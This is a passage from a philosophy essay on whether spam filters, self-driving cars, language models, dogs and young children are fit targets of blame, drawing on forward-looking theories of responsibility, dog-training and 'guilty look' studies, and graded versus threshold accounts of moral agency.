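If blame is any correction that works, the word adds nothing to "feedback". Suppose the user had corrected nothing, but over the following months 80 more messages containing "invoice" had reached her from people in her address book, whose mail the filter always lets through. The counts would then be 30 and 90, and the score 30/120 = 0.25. Her twenty clicks produced the same score, but here the filter would have improved without anyone blaming it for a fault. If she had instead cursed the filter all afternoon without clicking anything, she would have blamed it, but the score would have stayed at 0.75.

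Tigard (2021) argues in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* that existing accounts of responsibility can accommodate AI systems. But he concedes that consequence-based accounts of punishment may describe moral blame poorly, because they don't fully explain the attitudes involved and may fail to separate wrongdoers from everyone else.

The best answer is to look for the difference in the person who blames. Altehenger and Menges begin with a broad description of blame as a reaction to something of "negative normative significance" about someone or their behaviour. Even calmly unfriending someone on social media can count. By that description, a click made in response to the filter wrongly hiding an invoice might be blame, whereas the arrival of 80 ordinary messages is only more data.

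This preserves the distinction, but it somewhat weakens the view that blame extends to machines. As with the learning thermostat, the user's disapproval contributes nothing to the result, which would be the same if she had told an assistant to do the clicking. The improvement therefore gives her a reason to correct the filter, but no reason to blame it.

### Storms and fictional villains

Protest, signalling and conversation avoid this difficulty because they do not have to change the target, but for the same reason they seem to extend to almost anything. After a storm drowns a fishing crew, the villagers may rail against the sea together. This shows the bereaved families that they are not alone, and it may start the villagers talking about whether the boats should have gone out. Readers who condemn Iago, the schemer who ruins Othello in Shakespeare's play, show what they think of treachery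 and may become better at recognising it. Altehenger and Menges discuss only systems that are agents in List's undemanding sense, but their principle is not limited to agents, so it seems to give people a pro tanto reason to blame storms.

Defenders of blaming machines can reply that protest needs something to object to. The car in their example ranks a quick journey above pedestrians' lives, and people can call that ranking unacceptable, whereas a storm doesn't rank anything. Villagers who protest against a storm are expressing grief or protesting against whoever sent the boats out. The same reply covers signalling, since someone's anger at the car shows onlookers that the angry person rejects the car's priorities. Iago has priorities only within the play, but defenders can agree that condemning him has a point. People condemn him without supposing that he exists, and a pro tanto reason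 to keep doing so doesn't commit anyone to treating him as a member of the moral community.

That is a good reply, but it limits blame to things that have priorities, and it isn't obvious that the spam filter has any.

In a sense, the filter does weigh its mistakes, because its threshold for blocking messages implies how much worse it is to lose a wanted message than to have to delete a piece of spam. Of every four messages that score 0.75, about three are spam and one is wanted. Blocking all four makes sense only if losing the wanted one is less than three times as bad as having to delete a piece of spam. A threshold of 0.5 treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which is a poor weighting for a business that has bills to pay. A threshold of 0.9 would treat losing a wanted message as nine times as bad, and would have let the invoices through from the start. The maker chose 0.5, so someone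 who objects to that weighting is objecting to the maker's decision.

The self-driving car is a harder case if its ranking emerged from training and nobody chose it. Then there is something in the machine itself to protest, and there may be no one else to blame for the ranking. Someone may still be to blame for putting the car on the road without finding out what it would do.

### If machines might have welfare

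The claim that blame can't harm its target is very secure for the filter, which stores pairs of numbers. It is less secure for the systems that interest Altehenger and Menges, who call their own reasoning on the point sketchy and don't claim that AI systems lack moral status. It also becomes less secure as machines become better candidates for blame. In *Mindshaping and AI*, Dorsch considers social robots that people might shape into self-knowing agents able to regulate themselves by norms. Such robots would be much better candidates than a spam filter, but Dorsch warns that people would then have to provide for their welfare, using care already owed to humans and animals.

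The worry doesn't depend entirely on consciousness, since Altehenger and Menges count frustrated desires as a kind of harm. Suppose engineers give a machine the goal of avoiding blame, so that it will learn from being blamed. If the machine has desires in the thin sense Altehenger and Menges accept, blaming it would seem to frustrate one of those desires. They could answer that a system can adjust to negative feedback without wanting to avoid it, as the spam filter does. That is true, but they would have to show for each design that it works this way.

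Their best general reply is that uncertainty about a machine's welfare is only one consideration against blaming it. People blame one another although it certainly hurts, so a small chance of slight harm to a machine could hardly rule out blame that did a lot of good. They could also point out that protest and signalling work even when the target isn't listening, as when pedestrians denounce the car to the newspapers. Where the aim is to change the machine's behaviour, a neutral correction will often work instead of blame.

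This reduces the risk of harm, but it doesn't establish that nobody is wronged. If a woman's neighbours falsely blame her for a theft, they seem to treat her unfairly even if she never finds out or suffers for it. If a machine had the moral status that Altehenger and Menges leave open, blaming it without its knowledge might wrong it too. They can fairly respond that no one has reason to believe this of a word counter, and that it is still speculative for more sophisticated systems.

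Another objection does not depend on the machine's welfare. Babushkina (2020) argues in *Robots to Blame?* that blaming robots is morally wrong in itself and also fails to meet the rational constraints on blame. The second charge would stand even if the first were mistaken. Someone who fears a harmless spider is mistaken about it, even if the fear hurts no one. If blaming something likewise involves seeing it as having done wrong, then someone who blames the spam filter for the unpaid bill is mistaken about the filter, however much better it works afterwards.

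## A dog that steals food: training, scolding and responding to reasons

A dog is a far better candidate for blame than a spam filter. Campbell's dog wanted the chops and took them, and it would have minded a scolding. Shouting "Bad dog!" looks much more like blame than clicking a button does. Since the dog is an agent and scolding improves it, a forward-looking theorist who wants to exclude it from blame has to name something else it lacks. One answer is that it can't respond to reasons, or at least not to the right ones. Knowing what training does to a dog helps in judging that answer.

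### How training works

Dog trainers rely heavily on operant conditioning, a kind of learning in which the consequences of a behaviour change how often an animal repeats it. Reinforcement makes the behaviour more frequent, and punishment makes it less frequent. Either is "positive" if the trainer adds something and "negative" if the trainer takes something away. A biscuit for staying on the floor is positive reinforcement. Slackening a tight lead when the dog stops pulling is negative reinforcement. A shout when the dog jumps at the counter is positive punishment, and ending a game when it nips is negative punishment. The terms describe effects, whatever the trainer intended. If a lonely dog enjoys the attention when its owner shouts, and steals more often as a result, the shouting was reinforcement.

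Suppose a dog jumps up at the kitchen counter and steals a chop. The taste reinforces the jump, so the dog is more likely to try again when it next smells meat there. To change the consequences, its owner puts a little food on the counter, stands close by, and says "No" sharply whenever the dog's front paws leave the floor. When the dog stays down for a second or two, he gives it something tastier. Over many repetitions he makes it wait longer, moves further away and practises in other rooms, because a dog that behaves well in one place often doesn't in another.

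The consequence has to follow the behaviour closely, ideally within a second or so. If the dog eats the chops at noon and the owner shouts at six, the dog is probably greeting him at the door when he shouts. It may become wary of his return, but it is unlikely to connect the shouting with the chops. A person can accept blame at six for something she did at noon, or ten years ago, because she understands from the words which act she is being blamed for.

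An animal gradually gives up a behaviour that no longer brings a reward, which psychologists call extinction. A dog that no longer gets scraps at the table may beg harder for a while before it begs less. A single scrap can undo much of the progress, and begging that has stopped can return, because extinction doesn't erase what the dog learned earlier. Theft is especially hard to extinguish because the owner doesn't fully control the reward. Whenever the dog takes food he forgot to clear from the counter, that food reinforces jumping up.

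Training gives the dog new habits and expectations. The smell of meat on the counter used to make it jump, and now makes it sit and look at its owner. The dog can learn this without knowing that the meat belongs to somebody else. Scolding might also teach the dog to leave the meat alone only while someone is watching, which is less than the owner meant to teach. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (Schünemann, Keller and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that dogs take account of whether a human is paying attention when they decide whether to steal food.

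It isn't clear that punishing a dog works better than rewarding it. In *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars* (2020), China, Mills and Cooper divided 63 dogs with problems such as not coming when called into three groups of 21. Trainers nominated by the collar manufacturers used electronic collars on the first group and taught the second without them. Other professionals, who relied mainly on rewards, taught the third. Each dog had up to 150 minutes of training over five days. The researchers concluded that the collars were unnecessary. According to *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods* (2024), Sargisson and McLean objected that the reward group had different trainers and trained at a different time and place, and that nobody had measured how the dogs behaved beforehand. These are serious faults, so the study doesn't settle which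 method works best.

### Incentives and reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave what has become the standard account of reasons-responsiveness. They looked at the process that actually leads someone to act, such as ordinary deliberation, and divided its responsiveness into receptivity, the ability to recognise the reasons there are, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. To test for both, we keep the process the same, imagine different reasons, and ask what the person would recognise and do.

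Take a man who steals a bicycle. Would he have seen a reason to leave it if a policeman had been standing next to it, or if it had belonged to a disabled child? Fischer and Ravizza required his answers to form a pattern that other people can understand. Someone who sees a £100 fine as a good reason not to steal, but sees no such reason in a £1,000 fine, is not properly receptive. They required much less reactivity. It is enough that the man would act on a sufficient reason in some possible situation, since people who know perfectly well that they should stop, and don't, are still responsible. At least some of the reasons he can recognise must be moral ones. (Their full theory also requires people to have come to see themselves as fairly open to others' reactions to what they do.)

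A dog does well on the first part of this test. It leaves the chops alone if its owner is standing there, if it has a better bone, or if the meat has a bitter coating. It will probably work harder to reach a large piece of meat than a small one. These responses form an understandable pattern. If reasons-responsiveness meant only sensitivity to incentives, the dog would have it, and adding it to premise 1 of the overextension objection would exclude the thermostat with the microphone but not the dog.

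Two thefts can offer the dog the same incentives even though the moral reasons against them differ. In one case the chops are leftovers the owner was about to throw away. In the other they are the only food in the house for a sick child. The smell is the same, the dog is equally hungry, and nobody is in the room. A human thief could see that the second theft is worse, even if he went ahead with it. The dog has no obvious way to distinguish the two cases.

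This result is weaker evidence against the dog than it seems, because the dog doesn't know about the sick child, and a person who didn't know would take the chops just as readily. But the dog apparently lacks any idea of the kind of fact that matters, such as whose food it is. We can't establish this only by watching what it takes, because a thief who recognises a moral reason and ignores it would take the same chops. The difference might appear afterwards, if the thief feels guilty.

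### The guilty look

Many owners believe their dogs feel guilty. They come home to a dog that avoids their eyes, flattens its ears and slinks away, and then they find the empty plate. If the dog acts this way because it stole the food, it may be aware that it broke a rule.

Horowitz (2009), in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, tested this idea by videotaping 14 dogs. Each owner forbade the dog to take a piece of food and left the room. Either the dog ate the food or the experimenter removed it. When the owners returned, some scolded their dogs and others greeted them warmly. The dogs showed more of the guilty look when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the food. Among the scolded dogs, those that had obeyed showed a more intense guilty look.

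Dogs might still show some guilt when nobody scolds them. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced by the dogs' action*, studied 96 dogs and asked the owners not to speak to them. Half the dogs ate the forbidden food, and the experimenter took it away from the other half. In each half, the experimenter put a piece of food back for 24 dogs, so the visible evidence didn't always match what had happened. The owners watched their dogs for ten seconds and then said whether they thought their dog had eaten the food. Of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten it, 26 said their dog had, and so did 26 of the 48 whose dogs had not.

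An earlier study by Julie Hecht and two colleagues found that owners who relied on behaviour alone couldn't tell either. Owners in that study did beat chance overall, but Ostojić and colleagues point out that the owners had already seen how their dogs behaved in a trial run and may have relied on that.

These experiments remove the best everyday evidence that a dog which steals food recognises a reason it failed to act on, because the guilty look is probably a frightened response to an angry owner. They don't prove that dogs never feel guilt. The stranger who stayed in the room may have made the dogs forget the command, and if a dog hesitated, the experimenter tapped next to the food, which the dog may have taken as permission.

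### Blame that aims at moral agency

Jefferson appeals to the requirement of moral reasons in rejecting Smart's view that better behaviour is the only aim of blame. She thinks people hold one another responsible in order to develop their sensitivity to moral reasons and their willingness to act on them. A person who has stopped lying only because he fears being caught has improved in Smart's sense, but on her view blame has not yet achieved its purpose.

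Jefferson then defines responsible agency as "susceptibility to developing and maintaining moral agency through being held responsible". Like Smart's test, this definition makes who may be blamed depend on what blame achieves, but it sets a higher bar. Premise 1 becomes the claim that a being is a fit target of blame if holding it responsible can foster its moral agency. Jefferson concludes that dogs "do not qualify", since scolding makes the dog leave the chops alone, but nobody expects it to understand why taking them was wrong.

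Jefferson justifies blame by its general tendency to make people more moral, even though a particular rebuke may achieve nothing. One failed scolding therefore doesn't exempt the dog from blame. A being is exempt if no rebuke could ever teach it to grasp moral considerations. If some human beings can't grasp them, she says, others will have to manage their behaviour with rules of the form "if you do x, we will do y". The owner scolding the dog in the kitchen is managing its behaviour in much the same way.

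A critic might ask why this one effect should decide who is fit for blame. After all, when a dog stops stealing food, the household benefits, and so does the dog, which no longer risks choking on bones. Jefferson can reply that these benefits justify training the dog, which is a different practice from holding it responsible. When people blame a thief, they want him to acknowledge that he did wrong, and they are dissatisfied if he merely starts avoiding shops with cameras. The reply is convincing, but it relies on a claim about what people want from those they blame, and Strawson could accept that claim without thinking that the benefits of blame justify it.

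Aristotle said that children and other animals act voluntarily, and he connected voluntary action with praise and blame. He seems to imply that animals are morally responsible, which few of his readers think he believed. Schauber (2003), in *Aristotle on Animals, Agency, and Voluntariness*, argues that praising and blaming are not the same as holding responsible. On this view, "Bad dog!" really is blame, and praising and blaming dogs can be reasonable and sometimes has good results, although dogs are not morally responsible. This fits how people talk, but it doesn't help the forward-looking theorist much. If blame in this sense can be proper without responsibility, the theorist still has to explain what more holding a person responsible involves, which is what critics of Smart wanted to know.

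### Moral motives without responsibility

Jefferson excludes dogs on the assumption that they can't respond to moral reasons, which some philosophers dispute. On a busy highway in Chile, a vehicle knocked a dog unconscious, and another dog made its way through the traffic and dragged it to safety. Delon uses the story to discuss Mark Rowlands, who argues that some animals are "moral subjects", which act for moral reasons without being morally responsible. On this view, the rescuer acts for a moral reason if its companion's distress upsets it and moves it to help, even if it can't think "This is bad", because distress really is bad and a reason to help. In Rowlands's view, such animals aren't responsible, because they don't understand what they are doing well enough to evaluate it.

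Nomy Arpaly, another philosopher whom Delon discusses, thinks that dogs sometimes come close to responding to moral reasons but can't do it, because they can't keep track of things like respect for persons, as even unsophisticated people can. But she also holds that someone can act well without knowing it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps the enslaved Jim to escape while believing that he is doing wrong. He deserves credit because he responds to what makes the act right, which is that Jim is a person and his friend.

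Delon argues that this makes Rowlands's position unstable, because animals turn out to be either more responsible or less moral than he claims. If Finn is responsible for his good deed because it expresses concern for Jim, and the dog's rescue expresses real concern for its companion, then the dog should get some credit too. And if it can get credit for showing concern, it could presumably deserve blame for failing to. One could avoid that conclusion by denying that the dog's concern is moral, but then "moral subject" means less than Rowlands wanted it to.

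The rescue is a single anecdote, and nobody knows what the rescuing dog wanted. Even on Rowlands's reading, it doesn't make the dog that steals food a fit target of blame. A dog that responds to another's distress may still be unable to respond to the relevant reason here, which is that the chops belong to someone. Jefferson would also ask whether holding the dog responsible could develop its concern for others. Reproaching a dog for leaving its companion in the road would probably only frighten it.

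Delon says that dogs are not moral agents, but his view is closer to Rowlands's than this suggests. He borrows Gary Watson's distinction between two kinds of responsibility, one in which an act reflects well or badly on whoever did it and one in which people can demand that the agent answer for it. Delon suggests that a dog may be brave or foolish, and that its owner may approve or disapprove of it for that, but that nobody should demand an answer from it. He also worries about the effects of seeing animals as moral agents. He cites a study in which people gave less moral standing to animals they perceived as harmful, regardless of how intelligent or sentient the animals were. Coyotes and wolves, for example, might suffer if farmers thought them wicked as well as a nuisance.

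### Dogs that object

A dog can also be the one making the complaint. Behdadi points out that blame involves someone who complains and someone who is supposed to answer, and that philosophers have mostly asked whether animals could be the one who answers. In one of Behdadi's examples, a visitor reaches out to pat a dog called Molly on the head. She ducks and licks her snout. He keeps trying, so she pins back her ears, then growls, and finally snaps at the air. Behdadi thinks Molly is blaming the visitor for a rude greeting.

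Molly's anger at the visitor seems closer to blame than to the annoyance people feel when a door sticks. Behdadi distinguishes the two by what makes the anger subside. Annoyance ends when the obstacle is gone. Blame is a message, so it subsides when the person who receives it shows that he has understood. Molly sends no such message to mosquitoes, which she just avoids or kills. She gives the visitor several warnings first, and he can respond by backing away, lowering his head and speaking softly.

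We can't tell from this example which explanation is right, because a visitor who backs away both removes the nuisance and acknowledges the complaint. A more informative test would compare a vet who speaks softly and looks away but has to keep handling the dog with a visitor who withdraws his hand only because his phone has rung. If Molly calmed down for the vet and stayed angry with the visitor, that would support Behdadi's view. Growling also has an obvious use unrelated to blame, since it can prevent a fight in which the dog might get hurt.

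If dogs do blame people, they should care whether an injury was deliberate, as Strawson's man with the trodden hand does. Some evidence suggests that they notice the difference. In a study by Schünemann and colleagues, an experimenter fed 51 dogs by hand through a gap in a transparent partition. Sometimes she pulled the food back on purpose, sometimes she dropped it clumsily, and sometimes the gap was blocked. Each time the food ended up on the floor on her side, and the dog could walk round the partition to get it. On average, 43 per cent of a dog's total hesitation time came when the experimenter had withheld the food on purpose, 32 per cent when she had dropped it and 25 per cent when the gap was blocked. The dogs seemed to treat the food as forbidden when she had meant to keep it.

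The dogs may have learned simpler rules, for instance that food someone pulls away is not worth approaching. The experimenter in the original test also said "ha-ha!", "oops!" or "oh!" depending on the situation. *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) noted this and repeated the test with tighter controls. In its first experiment, with 48 dogs, the experimenter wore a mask, kept quiet and held a neutral expression, and the dogs couldn't get round the barrier. For 30 seconds at a time, she teased the dog with food, fumbled it or pushed it against a blocked hole. Across two experiments with 96 dogs in total, the dogs were more impatient with teasing than with inability, and computer tracking of their movements confirmed the difference. But when the dogs could later choose between experimenters, they showed no measurable preference. Resentment usually outlasts the incident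 that caused it, so this result counts somewhat against the idea that the dogs blamed the teaser, although the teasing may have been too brief and minor to cause lasting resentment.

Behdadi argues that blaming a dog would often be unfair and unintelligible to it, because a dog often can't tell what a person's anger is about and may not be able to restrain itself even if it can. Michael McKenna has argued that the ability to hold others responsible and the ability to be responsible go together, as speaking a language goes with understanding it. Behdadi accepts that the same abilities underlie both, but denies that two parties must be equally answerable to each other. A human can read a book about how dogs like to be greeted, but a dog has no such help with human customs. So Molly may have a complaint against the visitor even if her owner has none against her over the chops.

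In an earlier paper, which Delon discusses, Behdadi made the stronger claim that dogs and their relatives protest against breaches of the rules when they play, and respond to protests, using posture, movement and sound to do something like explaining or acknowledging a fault. Delon takes this to mean that they could be accountable to one another without being accountable to us. Play is also the hardest case for Jefferson, because if an older dog's protests teach a puppy to notice when its playmate has had enough, then something resembling blame is developing something resembling moral agency. She could answer that rules of play needn't be moral rules, and Delon raises the possibility that animals follow norms without having a morality. But her verdict on dogs would then depend partly on what biologists discover about play.

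### What separates a dog from a machine

None of this makes it appropriate to blame the dog for the theft, but correcting a dog still seems very different from correcting a spam filter, partly because a dog has feelings. *Does training method matter?* (Vieira de Castro, Fuchs and colleagues, 2020) compared 92 dogs from classes that used mainly rewards, mainly unpleasant methods or a mixture. According to the review *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*, the 28 dogs trained mainly with unpleasant methods showed more signs of stress in training and had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva afterwards. They were also more pessimistic. To measure this, researchers teach a dog that a bowl in one place contains food and a bowl in another doesn't, then put the bowl in between and see how quickly the dog approaches it.

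Casey and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs are more pessimistic if their owners use two or more aversive training methods*, found a similar difference in 50 matched pairs of dogs. Neither study assigned dogs to methods at random, so owners of nervous dogs may have chosen harsher training. A randomised trial in the same review avoids that problem, but it tested how often dogs were rewarded. Dogs rewarded for only 60 per cent of their correct responses learned as fast as dogs rewarded every time, but became more pessimistic.

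These findings give owners a reason to train dogs gently, but they don't bear on whether a dog is fit for blame, since a mouse can suffer too. If anything, they make blaming dogs harder to justify. Altehenger and Menges defended blaming machines partly on the ground that blame can't hurt them, which isn't true of dogs. Even the dispute about electronic collars is about welfare and results. Sargisson and McLean argue that a few well-judged shocks may be morally appropriate if they stop behaviour for which the dog might otherwise be put down, but their argument doesn't depend on the dog deserving the shocks.

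Feelings would matter more directly if a fit target of blame had to be able to feel guilty. A machine without feelings could then never qualify, however well it understood morality. A dog might not qualify either, because the experiments on the guilty look suggest that its distress at a scolding is fear of the person scolding it rather than guilt.

A dog also comes to training with desires that no trainer gave it, such as a liking for meat, and its owner has to work with them or against them. Unlike the spam filter's priorities, which its maker chose, the dog's appetite was nobody's choice, although breeders have influenced it. This bears on blame because it makes the theft more clearly the dog's own act, even if the owner may be to blame for leaving the plate within reach. But a fox that kills hens also acts on its own desires, and that doesn't make it more wicked. The difference between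 dogs and machines may also be smaller for a machine like the self-driving car, if nobody chose its priorities.

Finally, an owner who lives with a dog may trust it with the baby, and feel hurt as well as alarmed when it snaps. If blame is a response to damage in a relationship, as Scanlon thinks, a dog has more of the right kind of relationship with its owner than a filter has with its user. Delon suggests that the trust and affection between people and their companion animals might provide the shared setting that accountability needs. Some of what an owner owes a dog is a matter of kindness or fairness, such as patience and rules it can follow.

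Sharing a home is relevant to blame only if each party can come to understand what the other expects. Dogs can do this to some extent, since they learn where they may sleep and which person will give in. But even after ten years, a dog still can't tell its owner why it took food. A child in the same home hears many of the same scoldings, and within a few years she can tell her parents that she took the food because her brother had more, and that it wasn't fair.

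## A small child who hits a playmate: a threshold or a matter of degree

At age one, Jane hits a boy called Jimmy because he is holding a toy she wants. Her father takes her hand away and says "no". At four she kicks him. Her father tells her off, explains that kicking is wrong, asks how she would feel if somebody kicked her, and cancels her usual evening half hour of computer games. At nine she pushes Jimmy off a wall, and this time her father holds her to account. He asks why she did it, tells her that her answer isn't good enough, and leaves her to work out how to make it up to Jimmy.

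The first two scenes come from Jefferson, though she doesn't name the one-year-old or give Jane's age. She says she doesn't blame the one-year-old at all. Nobody can expect a child that small to have a concept of wrongness, so adults rely on conditioning, much as the owner of Campbell's dog does. Adults give four-year-old Jane real explanations mixed with some play-acting, because they often impress on a child how serious something is without feeling the resentment they would feel towards a grown-up. Strawson thought parents could take neither of his two attitudes towards young children in a pure form. Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, quotes his remark that "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances."

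If there is no particular age at which blaming a child stops being a rehearsal and becomes real blame, then premise 4 of the overextension objection, that fitness for blame is all or nothing, looks doubtful. Jane seems to be a fit target for blame to some extent at four and to a greater extent at nine.

### Partly responsible, or not yet responsible

People commonly say that small children are not yet responsible for what they do, but also that adults should hold them responsible because that is how children learn. Jefferson has to reject the first claim. By her definition, Jane is already a responsible agent because being held responsible develops her moral agency. In her view, adults "hold the partially responsible partially responsible", which is why Jane's telling-off includes more explanation than an adult's would and she loses only some computer games.

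Vargas (2013), in *Building Better Beings*, can keep both. Like Jefferson, Vargas justifies praise and blame by the moral agency they develop, but he gives a separate account of the abilities that make someone a responsible agent. Jane can lack those abilities at four and still be a suitable target of praise and blame, because being praised and blamed will help her acquire them. This directly rejects premise 1, since the fact that a scolding does her good no longer shows whether she is a responsible agent.

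The separation has a cost, which Jefferson takes from Victoria McGeer, another forward-looking theorist. If the benefits of the practice are one thing and responsible agency another, the benefits might justify holding someone responsible who, on the theory's own account, isn't. That seems harmless when Jane's father scolds her for her own good. It would be less harmless if a nursery teacher made an example of a one-year-old to impress the four-year-olds. (Jefferson admits that a version of the problem also arises for her, because she counts the effects of blame on everybody who takes part in the practice.)

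Brandenburg (2021), in *Consequentialism and the Responsibility of Children*, thinks that Jefferson and McGeer treat children and adults as too much alike. When adults talk to a young child about kicking, they hold her to the expectation that she will keep learning, and Brandenburg does not think she deserves blame for the kick. Blame between adults can also show the person who complains where the other stands, since she often doesn't know how he will respond. If a woman discovers that her friend sees nothing wrong with having lied to her, she can stop confiding in him, which is good for her even if he has learned nothing. But if Jane says at four that kicking is fine, her father doesn't conclude that they have different values or distance himself from her.

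Brandenburg adds that if moral education were blame's only purpose, adults should probably treat one another more like children, with more patience and fewer grudges. Jefferson might welcome this, since she says people should change any practice of blame that fails to make them more moral. Brandenburg is right that adults also blame to find things out, but this difference between adults and children can develop slowly. At nine, Jane may insist that she pushed Jimmy because he was tormenting a smaller boy. Her father might not persuade her that she was wrong, and he might end up less sure himself.

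Sometimes a parent treats a child as more capable than she is to help her become so. Philosophers call this proleptic blame. Jane's father might say, "You knew how much that would upset him," when he suspects that she only half knew. Brandenburg discusses a version of the idea from Benjamin Bagley, who argues that the harshness of blame expresses a readiness to oppose the wrongdoer if he won't accept the moral considerations he neglected, and that this helps move him to accept them. Proleptic blame fits Vargas's account easily, since its point is to hold someone responsible beyond her current abilities. Jefferson would presumably count the overstatement of the child's abilities as part of the play-acting. On either account, proleptic blame works only on someone who can develop the abilities attributed to her. A dog will never understand that the chops were for a sick child, however often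 its owner tells it that it knew.

### Why being easy to change doesn't count

Jefferson points out that if responsibility were proportional to susceptibility to influence, children would wrongly count as more responsible than adults, because small children are easier to influence. A four-year-old may stop kicking after a week of explanations and cancelled games, whereas her grandfather has been interrupting people for sixty years despite his family's objections. This is a problem for forward-looking theorists who think responsibility comes in degrees, if they expect the degree to match how much good the blame does.

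The same ranking would put some machines above both of them. Suppose engineers fine-tune a language model on a few hundred examples of polite replies, and by evening it has stopped insulting its users. It has changed faster and more thoroughly than Jane, and her grandfather hasn't changed at all. On the proportional view, the model would be the fittest target of blame in the family. (The engineers have also not blamed it for anything, but the ranking would be wrong even if they had done it all by reproaching the model.)

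Jefferson answers that the relevant susceptibility is to moral considerations, meaning the ability to be moved by moral reasons to act or refrain from acting. The grandfather has more of this ability than Jane, even though he uses little of it at dinner. How easily a model changes under fine-tuning doesn't show whether it has this ability, because engineers could use the same method to make the model rude again.

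This answer seems right, but it doesn't quite fit Jefferson's definition of a responsible agent. A four-year-old has more moral development ahead of her than an adult, so she would also rank higher in susceptibility to *developing* moral agency. Jefferson considers a person so wise that she can develop no further, who nevertheless does something wrong. If she can't learn from blame, the definition seems to exempt her. Jefferson doubts that such a person could exist, since anyone who does an avoidable wrong still has some wisdom or self-control to acquire. If the wise person fails only when doing the right thing is extraordinarily hard, blame would be inappropriate for that reason. The definition also mentions maintaining moral agency, which helps with adults, but it can then settle only whether someone is a responsible agent. How responsible she is depends on her current abilities, which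 the expected benefits of blaming her don't measure.

### What varies by degree

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, start from Fischer and Ravizza's test for recognising reasons and acting on them, and propose two measures of those abilities. The first concerns acting on reasons. Two friends, Marcia and Thomas, each promised to meet someone at the airport, but neither turned up. Marcia was depressed and couldn't get herself off the couch, while Thomas was watching one of his favourite films. Both knew they should go, and both would have left home for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both pass Fischer and Ravizza's undemanding test. But Thomas would have gone if something duller had been on television, whereas only something like the fire would have moved Marcia. According to Coates and Swenson, the less the situation would have had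 to differ for someone to act on a sufficient reason, the more responsible that person is, so Thomas is more to blame than Marcia.

Coates and Swenson's second measure is which reasons someone recognises, and whether those reasons form a pattern that other people can understand. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Either would have stayed out if they had noticed a security camera, so they score about the same on the first measure. But Alexandra is sensitive to a narrower range of moral reasons than a normal adult and applies them less consistently, because she has less life experience. Coates and Swenson conclude that she is less responsible than Davis. They add that teenagers have more trouble controlling their impulses, so in practice she would probably score lower on both measures.

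In *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, Kaiserman (2020) similarly proposes that an act is free to the extent that the person was sensitive to reasons for or against it.

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that such measures are incomplete, because blame also depends on how difficult it would have been to do the right thing and how much the person would have had to sacrifice. Two nine-year-olds might illustrate this. Both hit Jimmy, and both would have held back if a teacher had looked up at that moment. One would only have had to remember the rule. Jimmy had taunted the other all morning, so that child would have had to control their rage. An equally small change would have stopped each of them, but holding back would have been much harder for the second child.

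However, Hartford argues in *Difficulty & quality of will* that difficulty doesn't always reduce blame and can even increase it, depending on what it reveals about the person's will. If a boy finds it hard to stop hitting Jimmy because he so enjoys hearing him cry, that difficulty doesn't make him less blameworthy.

Marcia's depression, like the bad upbringing in Campbell's example, affects only how much she is to blame for what she did. Alexandra's age affects nearly everything she does, so her case is closer to the question of whether she is fit to be blamed at all. On a graded view, the same measures can apply to both.

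### Ten variations with a tricycle

An invented example shows how a threshold rule and a graded rule differ. Jimmy is riding a tricycle, and Jane wants it and could pull him off. Each of ten variations adds one fact that gives her a moral reason. In eight, she has a reason to leave him alone, for example because she promised him the tricycle until lunch or because he has just heard that his rabbit died. In the other two, she has a reason to pull him off at once, because he is rolling towards a pond or his scarf has caught in the wheel. We record whether she can explain why the added fact matters and whether she then acts accordingly. An adult faces the same choices in the same garden, and a language model faces them by controlling a character in a text game. Researchers have given language models real moral problems, but all the numbers in this example are invented.

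| | Reasons recognised (out of 10) | Reasons recognised and acted on (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Jane at four | 4 | 2 |
| Jane at nine | 7 | 6 |
| Adult | 10 | 9 |
| Language model | 9 | 5 |

The last column has to require recognition as well as the right behaviour. Otherwise a brick would score 8, because it would leave Jimmy alone in every variation where he should be left alone.

Suppose that, under a threshold rule, anyone who recognises and acts on at least six of the ten reasons is a fit target of blame. Jane at nine and the adult are then equally fit targets, although she failed in four variations and he failed in one. Jane at four and the model are not fit targets at all. Lowering the threshold to five would make the model as fit a target as the adult, and raising it to seven would exclude Jane at nine.

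A graded rule divides the last column by ten, so Jane is a fit target to degree 0.2 at age four and 0.6 at age nine, the adult to 0.9 and the model to 0.5. If nine-year-old Jane is tired one morning and manages only five instead of six, her score falls by 0.1, but under the threshold rule she would stop being a fit target. Neither rule accounts for difficulty, so leaving Jimmy alone when he is being sweet counts as much as leaving him alone when he is sticking his tongue out.

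### Where to put the threshold

The philosopher Mele asks how an ordinary child's moral responsibility begins. On a threshold view, there must be a first act for which the child is responsible, even though she did much the same thing a week earlier, with almost the same abilities, and was not responsible at all.

Some thresholds are openly set by convention. English law treats nobody under ten as criminally responsible, although children don't change overnight on their tenth birthday. Courts need a clear cutoff, and age is easy to check. A defender of the threshold view could say that the real boundary is blurred, like the one between short and tall people, but that Jane at one is clearly below it and Jane at thirty is clearly above it. That is a fair answer to the charge that the boundary is arbitrary, but it doesn't help her father much, because she will spend most of her childhood in the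 blurred part.

The threshold could instead be a change that matters in itself, such as a child's first grasp that hurting people is wrong, but this too seems to develop gradually. Brandenburg notes that very young children already help, share and comfort others when no authority is present, and that psychologists disagree about why. She therefore finds it unclear from what age a child counts as responsible on Jefferson's account. A child may also start by following a rule to keep out of trouble and only see the point of it years later. If so, perhaps even saying "no" to a one-year-old eventually contributes to her moral agency, and the one-year-old would count as responsible too. Jefferson can reply that taking a child's hand away is not yet holding her responsible, so its later effects don't matter. This reply works for a one-year-old, but it leaves open when, between the ages of one and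 four, holding a child responsible begins.

Coates and Swenson report that Fischer and Ravizza combined the two views, treating responsibility as a threshold and blameworthiness as a matter of degree. Jane at nine could then be fully responsible but less blameworthy than an adult for the same push. This works well for children who have passed the threshold, but doesn't help to determine where the threshold is.

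### Keeping the thermostat out

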